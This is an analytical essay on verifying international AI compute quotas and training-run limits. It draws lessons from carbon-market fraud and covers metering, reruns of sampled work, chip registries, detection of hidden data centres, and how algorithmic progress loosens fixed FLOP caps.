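chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed efficiency)

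Suppose meters show that a site's H100s ran for a million chip-hours, and the operator declares 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding repeated computation. The inspector chooses what efficiency to assume. At 50% of the H100's peak of about 7 × 10^18 operations an hour, the declaration accounts for 800,000 chip-hours and leaves 200,000 unexplained.

Two different histories could explain that gap. The operator may have reached 40% efficiency, in which case the declared work took the whole million hours. Or it may have reached 50%, finished the declared work in 800,000 hours and used the rest for something else. An inspector who assumed 40% would clear the operator in either case, while one who assumed 50% would accuse it in either case.

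Baker and colleagues would set the assumed efficiency high, so that a skilled operator can't gain hidden hours by beating the estimate. This puts a burden on honest operators with less efficient software. To reduce it, the inspector could use the best efficiency that similar sites have achieved, and could help an operator reach it, possibly with compensation. Governments may dislike giving this help because it hands technical knowledge to a rival, but the rival's gain is limited, since large training runs commonly reach around 50% efficiency already.

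In the energy method, the inspector estimates operations by multiplying the electricity the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. If the chips used a million kilowatt-hours at 2 × 10^12 operations per joule, they performed 7.2 × 10^24 operations. This figure includes repeats, so the inspector has to decide how many repeats to allow before comparing it with the declaration.

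| Hardware FLOP allowed per declared FLOP | FLOP explained by a declaration of 4.8 × 10^24 | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 1.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 1.5 | 7.2 × 10^24 | None |

Under an allowance of 1.5, an operator that repeated half its operations would pass. So would one that repeated only a fifth of them and used the remaining 1.4 × 10^24 operations for undeclared work. The strictest rule would allow no repeats, but honest developers who repeat operations could then not explain their electricity use, and avoiding repeats would make training considerably less efficient. Baker and colleagues suggest writing a maximum ratio into the agreement, so that developers know in advance how much repetition they may use. Inference does not normally repeat operations, so the energy method suits it better.

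The energy a chip uses per operation also depends on the precision of the numbers, how much data the chip moves, its clock speed and its temperature. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that its chips' output varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. At a site with 10,000 chips, a 2% error equals the work of 200 chips. Measuring each chip separately would reduce the error but require thousands of sensors. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole building if the inspector subtracts the power used for cooling and other equipment.

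The pattern method counts an hour as explained only if the chips' power use matched what the declared work should produce. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this on 23.4 hours of recordings from a sensor that measures the current flowing to an AI chip. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, here inference and idling, and used it to flag anything else. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

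The same monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need to combine readings from many chips before acting on them. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which somebody would notice. If the recording contains training, the monitor can miss later training, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording. Kimpson's monitor separates training from inference but does not measure how much training took place, so it would suit a ban on training better than a limit on its size.

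### Re-running a sample of the work

These comparisons are reliable only if the declarations are accurate. Baker and colleagues propose testing a declaration by repeating a random part of the work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would pick two neighbouring copies, rerun the training between them with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the later copy. For inference, the inspector would rerun a sample of customers' requests.

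A small random sample can be enough to detect a false training record. If 5% of the segments in a record were false, rerunning 60 randomly chosen segments would find at least one false segment about 95% of the time, whether the record had 1,000 segments or 100,000. Sampling works less well when a record is false in only a few places, so Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment.

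A matching rerun shows that the declared work could have produced the model, but the operator may have constructed the record in some other way. To make this harder, the agreement could require developers to train on data in a verifiably random order, and inspectors could check that each saved copy fits the data it was trained on most recently better than earlier data. Compute accounting also helps, because an operator that has explained nearly all its chip-hours has little computing capacity left for fabricating records. Reruns and metering therefore support each other, and a weakness in one makes the other less reliable.

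An operator could also inflate the declared total by declaring the same work more than once or by including calculations that serve no purpose. Baker and colleagues propose requiring operators to minimize near-identical work, which efficient operators already do by storing results they expect to reuse. They also propose inspecting the code and checking intermediate results. They consider purposeless calculations the hardest of these problems to detect.

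Inflated declarations are more dangerous than double reporting by a cloud company and its customer, which only uses up quota. If the regime treats some kinds of work more strictly than others, an operator can declare harmless work twice to hide restricted work that it doesn't declare. Under a quota on all chip-hours, the operator gains nothing from this, because every metered hour counts, no matter what the chips did.

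Companies will not want to show foreign inspectors their models, code or customers' data, so the reruns would have to take place on equipment that both sides had secured. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, has published one such design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. It separates the devices that record traffic between machines from the isolated computers that later analyse the recordings, and it would not require the two sides to agree on a chip that both trust. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping inference data would add around 0.01% to the cost of inference.

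These tools are still at the research stage. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, because other industries already use them.

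Early results would often be ambiguous, like the 200,000 unexplained chip-hours above. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspect site more intensively, for example by raising the rate of random checks. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation. Operators would have a reason to keep careful records, because those that did would face fewer investigations.

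### Two servers and the choice of rate

An operator can understate its use without reporting impossible figures, because the same server performs different numbers of operations on different kinds of work. Baker and colleagues show this with two servers and two workloads, A and B. In a given period, server 1 can perform either 100 FLOP of A or 200 FLOP of B, and server 2 can perform either 200 FLOP of A or 100 FLOP of B. From the meters, the inspector can tell only that both servers ran for the whole period.

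| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 100 FLOP of A | 100 FLOP of B | 200 FLOP |
| Actual work | 200 FLOP of B | 200 FLOP of A | 400 FLOP |

The declaration looks complete, because 100 FLOP of A would keep server 1 busy for the whole period and 100 FLOP of B would do the same for server 2. The operator can also produce the results, since it did perform at least 100 FLOP of each workload. The other 200 FLOP are undeclared because the operator chooses which conversion rate applies to each server, and it chose the lower rate both times.

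To correct this, the inspector would accept a declaration only if it describes approximately efficient use of the servers. A declaration fails if assigning the work differently among the same servers would have completed more of one workload without completing less of the other. Here, swapping the workloads doubles both, so the declaration fails. If the operator insists that it performed only 100 FLOP of each, it has to explain what each server did for half the time, since swapping the workloads would have finished them in the other half.

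Most honest operators would lose nothing under this rule, because they already want as much work as possible from their servers. Some have good reasons to run them less efficiently, such as giving customers faster answers, and would need a way to prove it. The inspector would also have to measure each server's rate for each type of work, because an operator that supplied the rates could choose them to suit its declaration.

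### A company's own compute log

The same problem arises when a company converts many types of chip into one unit, as it would have to under the scheme that Larsen and Dean published in November 2026 to support their proposed 15% cap. The scheme would start with the company's own records. For each job, the company would log the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research, it would also log the job's owner, code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer work, it would log the customer's account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trained on the results.

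The company would then sort the jobs, partly by AI and partly by hand, into those that improve its AI systems and those that do not. It would convert all the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much hardware sat idle as spares, during breakdowns or before coming into use. Larsen and Dean suggest that the company publish the result every two weeks, along with its conversion rates, an estimate of the error, any discrepancies the independent auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as not improving AI. Larger projects would have a greater chance of selection.

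Conversion rates between chips can determine whether a company complies. Suppose it uses 200,000 hours on one type of chip to improve its AI and 800,000 hours on another type to serve customers. If an hour on each chip counts equally, improving AI takes 20% of its compute, which breaks a 15% cap. If an hour on the second chip counts double, the share falls to 11% and the company complies. Either rate could be defensible, because one chip may be faster for some work and slower for other work. Publishing the rates lets outsiders see the choice, but a regulator that wanted comparable figures would have to set the same rates for every company before the reporting period began.

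Logs kept by the company can also be wrong, whether by mistake or through dishonesty. Larsen and Dean worry most about work the company does on somebody else's chips and work it puts in the wrong category, and they note that both can happen without explicit deception. They therefore want the company to make specific statements about both in a document that carries legal penalties for false reporting. They would start with the safety framework covered by California's SB 53 and move as soon as possible to something with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

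### What an error of 6% would mean

Larsen and Dean do not consider this basic version strong enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They estimate that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. For a company at the 15% limit, the size of that error depends heavily on what the 6% is a share of. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents illustrate the difference.

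| If the error is 6% of | True share spent on improving AI | H100-equivalents over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | Up to 21% | 102,000 |
| The compute it reports as improving AI | Up to 15.9% | 15,300 |

If the error applies to all compute, a company could use two-fifths more compute than the limit allows to improve its AI and still pass the audit. To be sure the true share stayed within 15%, a regulator would then have to set the reported limit at 9%. If the error applies only to the reported category, a reported limit of about 14% would be enough. It is safer to plan for the wider interpretation, because the missing work could be hidden in any category, including customer service and idle chips.

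Under the wider interpretation, the error also matters more as the cap gets tighter. Lifland and colleagues suggested minimum shares for customers and safety research that would leave 5% for everything else. An error of six percentage points would raise that to 11%. Audits with this much error could confirm that a company had made a large cut, but not that it had obeyed a very low cap.

### Four ways that chips escape the records

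Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors who verify the allocation they can see must also rule out uses they can't see. Carbon regulators face the same problem with hidden power plants, but chips, unlike power plants, can be bought in small lots, shipped abroad or rented by the hour.

| Route | What official records show | What could reveal it |
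|---|---|---|
| Split orders | Several purchases, each too small to report | Adding up purchases by whoever controls the buyers |
| Front companies | Unrelated buyers with genuine papers | Payment records, interviews and site visits |
| Smuggled chips | Chips delivered to a permitted country | Checks of serial numbers at the declared site |
| Foreign clouds | Chips that never left a permitted country | The cloud company's customer records |

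Developers can split the work as well as the order. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist call dividing or altering work to avoid regulation "compute structuring". They derive a way to detect it from what cloud companies can realistically observe about their customers. Their method would help a regulator when cloud companies are willing to cooperate, but not when a developer owns its chips or a host doesn't want to know.

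Evidence of chip smuggling became much stronger in early December 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told two House committees that Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion, after earlier denials. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter summarising the press coverage, adds that Nvidia's general counsel contradicted Huang at times the next day, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren plans to refer Huang for perjury. A regulator relying on Nvidia's account of where its chips were would have accepted the denials.

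Restrictions on foreign clouds can move computing without reducing it. Parekh (2026) describes how US curbs are closing off Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and suggests that this may free capacity for American developers for a time. A quota that counted chip-hours by location would still cover the chips after they changed customers, unless the host country was outside the treaty.

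Several of these routes would be harder to use if a regulator knew where every chip was. Seven of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. None of this is more than a plan, so there is no record of how often such a registry would catch a missing chip. Its value would depend on inspections, because a registry entry shows only where somebody said a chip was. If 1% of the entries were false, checking 300 chips at random would expose at least one about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were false, which would be 5,000 chips in a registry of five million, the same check would expose at least one about 26% of the time.

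### What outsiders can already trace

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to estimate how much of the world's AI hardware outsiders can account for today.

| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, with no company identified | 1.1 million |
| Small or unknown owners elsewhere | 3.4 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. The data centres Epoch AI identified hold only about 15% of the total, or three million chips, though Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources such as permits and satellite images. Inspectors with treaty powers would do better. Most of the 4.5 million untraced chips may belong to ordinary companies that nobody has had a reason to list. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips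 have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden sites.

Undeclared data centres are harder to find when they are smaller. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. Below that size, a data centre begins to look like any other building, and there are far more buildings to check. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

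Whether that limit is good enough depends on the treaty. The table shows how long a site with 10,000 H100s running at peak speed would take to reach the ban thresholds proposed in draft treaties.

| Size of run | Time at peak speed |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 14 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Just under 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 19 months |

Real runs would take roughly twice as long. Even so, a site near the limit of satellite detection could break the strictest ban in little more than a day. Breaking the loosest would take about three years, and other evidence would probably accumulate in that time. The detection limit will probably also become a bigger problem for regulators. As chips become more efficient, 10 megawatts will power more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and as algorithms improve, developers will need less compute to reach the same capability.

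Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty would fail first at detecting hidden sites. They expect controls on monitored sites to hold up better, because inspectors who can't establish what the chips are doing can have the power cut off. They also expect that governments can track new chips, because production depends on very few companies. TSMC does almost all of the advanced manufacturing, three companies make the specialised memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

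If that tracking worked, hidden sites could contain only chips made before the treaty began, so the first inventory would matter more than any later one. If states declared 99% of the 20.2 million existing chips, the missing 202,000 would be enough for about 20 sites at the edge of satellite detection, assuming each chip was as powerful as an H100. That stock could not grow and would shrink as chips failed, but it could still matter for years.

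People may notice undeclared data centres that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants among those who would know about one, and suggest protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds challenge inspections, in which the United States or China could demand to see a site at random or on suspicion. It considers a single training run spread over many small sites, which have to exchange data, so evidence from one could lead inspectors to the rest. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. A small site working alone can't be traced through other sites, so Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts apply more strongly to it.

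## How far the comparison between carbon and compute holds

The argument that a compute quota would suffer the failures of carbon markets has four premises:

1. Units under a cap are scarce, so they have value and people will cheat to get them.
2. A registry records only what participants report.
3. Cheats have attacked carbon markets at every link that makes a cap hold.
4. A compute quota would depend on the same links.

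If two companies use the same permit, simple arithmetic shows that total use can exceed the cap, whether the permit covers a tonne of emissions or a chip-hour. Predictions about who would cheat on compute quotas, how often and with what result rely on an analogy with carbon markets, so they depend on how closely computing resembles pollution.

### Testing the premises

Units have value only when the cap is tight. In the EU's pilot phase the price of an allowance fell to zero, which left nothing to gain from stealing one. A quota on advanced chips would probably be tight, since companies asked to ship almost four times as many to China as the US government approved. But a limit on training runs could be loose without anyone outside the companies knowing. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that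 the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 FLOP. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would have given Anthropic little reason to cheat on those models, because they already complied.

A registry depends less on participants' own reports when it tracks rented chips than when it tracks power stations. Cloud companies already track use by the hour, as Christoph points out. They want to bill for every hour, while customers want to pay only for the hours they used, so an invoice gives a figure that two parties with opposing interests have accepted. This protection disappears if the developer owns its chips or if a government tells both companies what to write. Invoices also show the hours billed but not what the chips did.

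The evidence does not show that cheats have attacked every link in the carbon accounting chain. The worst documented cases are false measurements, such as China's forged coal samples, and worthless credits, such as those from Ukraine and Russia. Hungary's used credits went back on sale, but the EU's transaction log stopped anyone from surrendering them twice. Reviewers of trades under the Paris Agreement have found poor paperwork but no proven double claim. The known cases include no large fraud in which companies surrendered too few units, probably because a registry shows the shortfall at once. Other frauds may have gone undetected. The EU's cap has survived the known frauds, and Christoph estimates that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, partly because of the economic crisis.

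A compute quota that uses permits has all the same links. A ban on runs above a certain size issues no permits, so nobody can steal, copy or reuse one, and the ban depends entirely on finding and measuring the runs.

### Where compute is easier to control

A compute permit covers something a meter can record, so a regulator does not have to estimate what would have happened without the permit. The supply of chips is also much easier to control than the supply of coal, oil and gas. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could, in the worst case, halt production of new AI chips, because so few factories can make them. They consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible today. A secret factory would become feasible if a treaty had to cover much smaller amounts of computing, because simpler factories would then be good enough.

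The number of sites to monitor is also manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. By comparison, China's carbon market opened with 2,162 power companies. The estimate was probably too low even then, and companies have built many data centres since. It rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 when it includes all sites above 0.1 megawatts. A quota would have fewer participants than most carbon markets if it covered only large sites, but not if it covered small ones too.

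### Where compute is harder to control

Governments have a stronger motive to cheat on compute quotas than on carbon markets. Ukraine's government profited from worthless carbon credits but still published most of the project documents, while a government hiding an AI programme from a rival would publish nothing. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse limits if one-sided restraint would put them at a strategic disadvantage. They therefore judge their verification methods by whether the methods would work against a state determined to hide its activities, which is a much harder test than carbon auditors normally face.

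Inspection is also riskier for honest operators of AI chips than for honest power stations. A power station reveals little when someone measures its chimney emissions, but an inspector who can see what AI chips are doing may be able to copy the model, the code or the data. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single party can use the inspection system to shut down a competitor.

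Computing is also easier to relocate than polluting activity. A power station emits where it is built, while a developer can rent chips in another country. Koopmanschap and Barten add that new training methods need less communication between chips, so developers can spread a training run over scattered sites or consumer hardware. Most verification proposals focus on specialised AI chips in data centres and would miss some of this training.

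### What a 5% overrun would do

If power companies under a cap of 2 billion tonnes emit 5% too much, the extra 100 million tonnes do about 5% as much harm as the permitted emissions, because warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. It makes little difference which plants emitted them. The regulator can also take 100 million tonnes off the next cap.

Suppose a treaty allows 4 × 10^27 FLOP a year, divided into 40 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, and bans larger runs. If developers exceed the total by 5%, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the effect depends on how they use the excess.

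Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a way to compare the possibilities. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. For models built with the same methods and data, capability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

capability gain = 0.168 × ln(size of the run ÷ permitted size)

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so dividing a gain by 0.55 converts it into years of progress. The last column in the table shows the chance of reaching a dangerous capability, assuming for illustration that it appears somewhere between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP and is equally likely to appear at any doubling in that range.

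| Use of the extra 5% | Largest run | Capability gain | Equivalent progress | Chance of reaching the danger point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run is 5% too large | 1.05 × 10^26 | 0.008 | 5 days | 1% |
| One secret extra run | 2 × 10^26 | 0.12 | 11 weeks | 15% |
| All of it added to one permitted run | 3 × 10^26 | 0.18 | 4 months | 24% |

The same overrun is trivial in the first row and serious in the last. It may do no harm if no run crosses the danger point, but if one does, the treaty has failed at its main purpose, and a smaller quota next year won't undo that. Concentrating the overrun in one run also matters more as the total quota grows. With 400 permitted runs instead of 40, developers could add the extra 5% to one run and make it 21 times the permitted size, worth about 11 months of progress.

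These figures are rough. The 0.168 is an average from three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave values from 0.12 to 0.20, and all of those models used less compute than the runs in the example. The contrast with carbon is also a matter of degree, because some climate damage may have tipping points and some effects of computing, such as electricity use, are proportional to the amount of compute. If a government wanted a quota only to save electricity, which is one of the aims of *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a 5% overrun would matter about as much as it does for carbon.

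Under a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models, an audit has to be accurate enough to detect a single run large enough to matter. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, operating for a year at half their peak speed, would perform about 5.3 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 0.2% of that. Larsen and Dean hope to limit the error in audits of compute use to about 6%. If that meant 6% of the whole, 32 such runs could fit within the error. A carbon regulator could tolerate an error of that size, but a compute regulator would need to look for individual large jobs as well as checking the total.

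Even a perfectly enforced limit may not prevent harm, because a model trained within it could still be dangerous. Christoph warns that "compute is not harm". Baker and colleagues similarly argue that proving a run stayed below a FLOP limit does not prove that the limit addresses the risk.

### A unit that buys more each year

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will warm the planet about as much as one emitted in 2026, but the same number of FLOPs will probably produce a more capable model in 2030 because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. A fixed FLOP quota therefore loosens over time even if every report is honest and every permit is used once. This is closer to the over-allocation of the EU's pilot phase than to fraud, but the loosening starts again after every correction.

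Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. They removed the effect of extra compute from the capability gains of the best models and found that better algorithms added 0.297 units of capability a year. Since multiplying compute by e adds 0.168 units, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The uncertainty ranges from no change to a factor of 50. For the models that used compute most efficiently, the central estimate was a factor of nine, with a range of 3 to 40.

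For a fixed quota of 10^26 FLOP, the table shows how many FLOP developers would have needed to get the same result when the quota began.

| Time since the quota began | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Ninefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 8.1 × 10^27 |
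| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 7.3 × 10^28 |

At the sixfold annual rate, the quota loosens by 5% every ten days. In less than five months, it loosens by as much as the secret run in the overrun example. To offset this, the regulator would have to cut the quota by 83% a year. The EU took about two decades to cut covered emissions by 47%, and the regulator would have to cut a FLOP quota by that much every four months. The strictest and loosest bans in the draft treaties differ by a factor of 1,000, which is just under four years of progress at this rate.

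The loosening also makes cheating easier. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach the threshold in the loosest draft ban. After one year of sixfold progress, it could match that result in about six months, and after two such years, in about one month.

### Is six the right number?

Recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up since the 2025 estimate. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Kaplan thinks that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws. Since June, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP.

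Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. Since early 2026 it has improved about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't mean efficiency is improving seven times faster, because extra compute also improves the measure, and progress on capability tests has not sped up as much. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. If algorithmic progress alone doubled in speed, two years of gains would fit into one, and the quota would loosen by a factor of 36 a year.

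Algorithmic progress may be slower under a quota. Many new algorithms work better in larger runs, so measurements taken while companies were scaling up overstate what the algorithms would achieve at a fixed size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a gain of about 3 falls to 2.5 when compute is held constant. Davidson thinks the real correction is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their runs have grown much. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test the effect.

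Finding better algorithms also takes compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, a company spends 64% of its compute on improving AI. Cutting that to their proposed 15% would reduce progress to about 52% of its former speed if labour did not change, and the sixfold annual gain would become 2.5-fold. The slowdown could be greater, because AI agents now do some of the labour and they need compute too. A cap on the size of training runs would not have this effect, because it does not limit experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a quota on all of a company's computing would slow the loosening more than the small size of recent training runs suggests.

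*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's disclosure was very bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's statement covered "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more. Both points are fair. The disclosure weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26 much more than it weakens the case for limiting compute in general.

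A regulator could avoid the drift in a FLOP's value by limiting something closer to capability, but such measures are easier to manipulate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on the text-prediction measure that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham studied. Kaplan objects that this measure misses what models learn in later training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's capability index, 137 to 149. A company could also make its result look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for text prediction. FLOPs are easier for an outsider to check.

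### Which carbon lessons transfer

| Lesson from carbon markets | Under a compute quota | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Count each unit once and cancel it after use | Carries over to any scheme with permits | The arithmetic is the same for any unit |
| Cheats go to the country with the weakest checks | Carries over | Buyers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
| Don't let companies choose their own auditors | Carries over | Deciding which work improves AI leaves auditors even more discretion |
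| Set the first cap from measured data | Carries over | Chips missing from the first inventory could stay hidden for years |
| Independent inspectors can visit and measure | Weakens | Operators have more secrets, and states may be the cheats |
| Make up an overrun from the next cap | Weakens | Nobody can undo a dangerous model |
| Guard against inflated baselines and invented projects | Does not apply, unless the scheme issues credits | Permits need no baseline |
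| Stop VAT fraud on the units | Does not apply, unless companies can sell permits | The fraud needs taxable sales |
| A unit does about the same harm every year | Does not apply | Better algorithms make each FLOP more useful |

The lessons about bookkeeping transfer best because they depend least on what the units measure. The lessons about inspection transfer less well, and a compute treaty would have to borrow more from arms control, where governments expect each other to hide things. Carbon markets offer almost no guidance on regulating a unit whose effect grows severalfold in a year. The EU can wait a few years between reviews of its cap, but a compute regulator that waited two years could find its quota 36 times looser.

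## Rules a compute quota would need, and where it would fail

Carbon regulators have tested solutions to some of the problems a compute quota would face, but they have no solution to others. The table gives a rule for each of the four links between true use and the cap. The rules are for a quota on chip-hours, converted into H100-equivalents at published rates and counted against the state where the chips run.

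| Link | Rule | Carbon reform behind it | Strength of the evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. True use is no more than measured use | Register every chip before setting the quota, meter declared sites, and choose sites for inspection at random | The EU set its 2008 cap from verified emissions; a UN committee supervised some Joint Implementation projects | Weak: a surplus returned after 2008, and the supervised projects earned only 3% of credits | Sites that nobody declares |
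| 2. Measured use is no more than units surrendered | Lock units before a run, cancel them for measured use, and carry any shortfall into the next year | The EU registry blocks accounts without a verified report and adds up each operator's balance over the whole period | Strong for companies, weak for states | No authority can fine a state |
| 3. Units surrendered are no more than units issued, each counted once | One log approves every transfer and surrender, and used units never return | The check that the EU added in December 2009 | Strong: used credits reached the Paris exchange, but nobody could surrender them again | Units from a registry outside the log |
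| 4. Units issued are no more than the cap | One body issues a fixed total, accepts no credits, and lowers the total every few months | Germany and New Zealand stopped accepting whole types of credit | Strong for refusing credits; none for lowering the total that fast | Better algorithms |

These rules protect only the total, so a quota meant to prevent dangerous models would also need a ceiling on any single run.

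Some of the rules already exist as draft treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each state to register its chip clusters within 120 days and update the list every 90 days. To move AI chips, a state would need approval from the treaty's technical body, requested at least 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, so a state could not write chips off and keep using them. If two methods of counting FLOP gave different figures, the higher one would apply.

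### Three states and 1,000 units

Suppose states A, B and C share a cap of 1,000 units, each covering a million chip-hours. A single registry numbers the units and gives 400 to A, 350 to B and 250 to C. A company from A rents chips in C, so A transfers 50 units to C. A developer in C then plans a run that may need 100 units, and the registry locks them. The run stops early, and meters show it used 60 units, so the developer surrenders 60 and the registry releases the other 40.

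| Step | A holds | B holds | C holds | Locked | Cancelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 400 | 350 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A transfers 50 to C | 350 | 350 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Registry locks 100 | 350 | 350 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Developer surrenders 60 | 350 | 350 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Registry refunds 40 | 350 | 350 | 240 | 0 | 60 | 1,000 |

The total never changes, and the registry can confirm this after every entry. The next table lists five ways to count something twice and the check that stops each.

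| Attempt | Extra use, in units | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| B's regulator issues 50 units for a data centre that A has already counted | 50 | Only the common registry can issue units, and it stops at number 1,000 |
| A's companies surrender the 50 units that A transferred to C | 50 | The registry lists C as the holder |
| The developer pledges its 100 locked units to a second run | 100 | Nobody can pledge a locked unit |
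| The developer finishes the run, using all 100 units, and still claims the refund | 40 | The registry releases units only after inspectors have read the meters |
| The developer uses its receipt for 60 units to cover work at another site | 60 | The receipt lists the chips and hours it covers |

Four of these checks need only the registry's records, but the refund check needs an accurate meter reading. If A's companies ignored the registry and used 400 units while A held 350, the year-end comparison would show the shortfall. The registry would not detect 40 units of work that B ran in an undeclared warehouse, because every row would still add up to 1,000.

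### Should states be able to sell their units?

Trade gets more value out of the same cap. Suppose one more unit is worth $5 million to a company in B and $2 million to a company in A. Moving 50 units from A to B creates $150 million of value without raising total computing. An official setting fixed rations would have to know both figures, but a buyer and a seller can agree on a price without disclosing them. Christoph makes this case and adds that a market avoids rigid, detailed rules that go out of date. Trade would also give states with few data centres a reason to join, since they could sell their unused units. The price also makes it visible when a cap is too loose, as happened when the EU's allowance price fell to zero in 2007.

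Trading moves quota units to whoever gains most from them, which could be the developer closest to a dangerous model. A cap on the compute used in any single training run would help, but the developer could still use the extra units for experiments.

Trade also rewards anyone who finds a way to use less compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* calls this its main benefit, and argues that US export rules pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek towards the efficient methods that made it competitive. Such methods help if the quota is meant to save electricity, but they loosen the cap if it is meant to hold back capabilities. Resale would also invite tax fraud and reward governments when their companies report low compute use. The market might not work well either, because the United States and China would hold most of the units and might refuse to sell to each other.

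Whether a quota should allow trade from the start depends on its purpose. A quota meant to save electricity should, but one meant to prevent dangerous models should begin with fixed national rations and allow only the kind of transfer that A made to C. A state could give units for a named site to another state that hosts its companies, and the host could not pass them on.

Each government could still capture part of the gain from trade by auctioning its ration to its own companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that a permit charge collected before anyone builds, as in the *Plan A* scenario, is harder to evade than a later tax.

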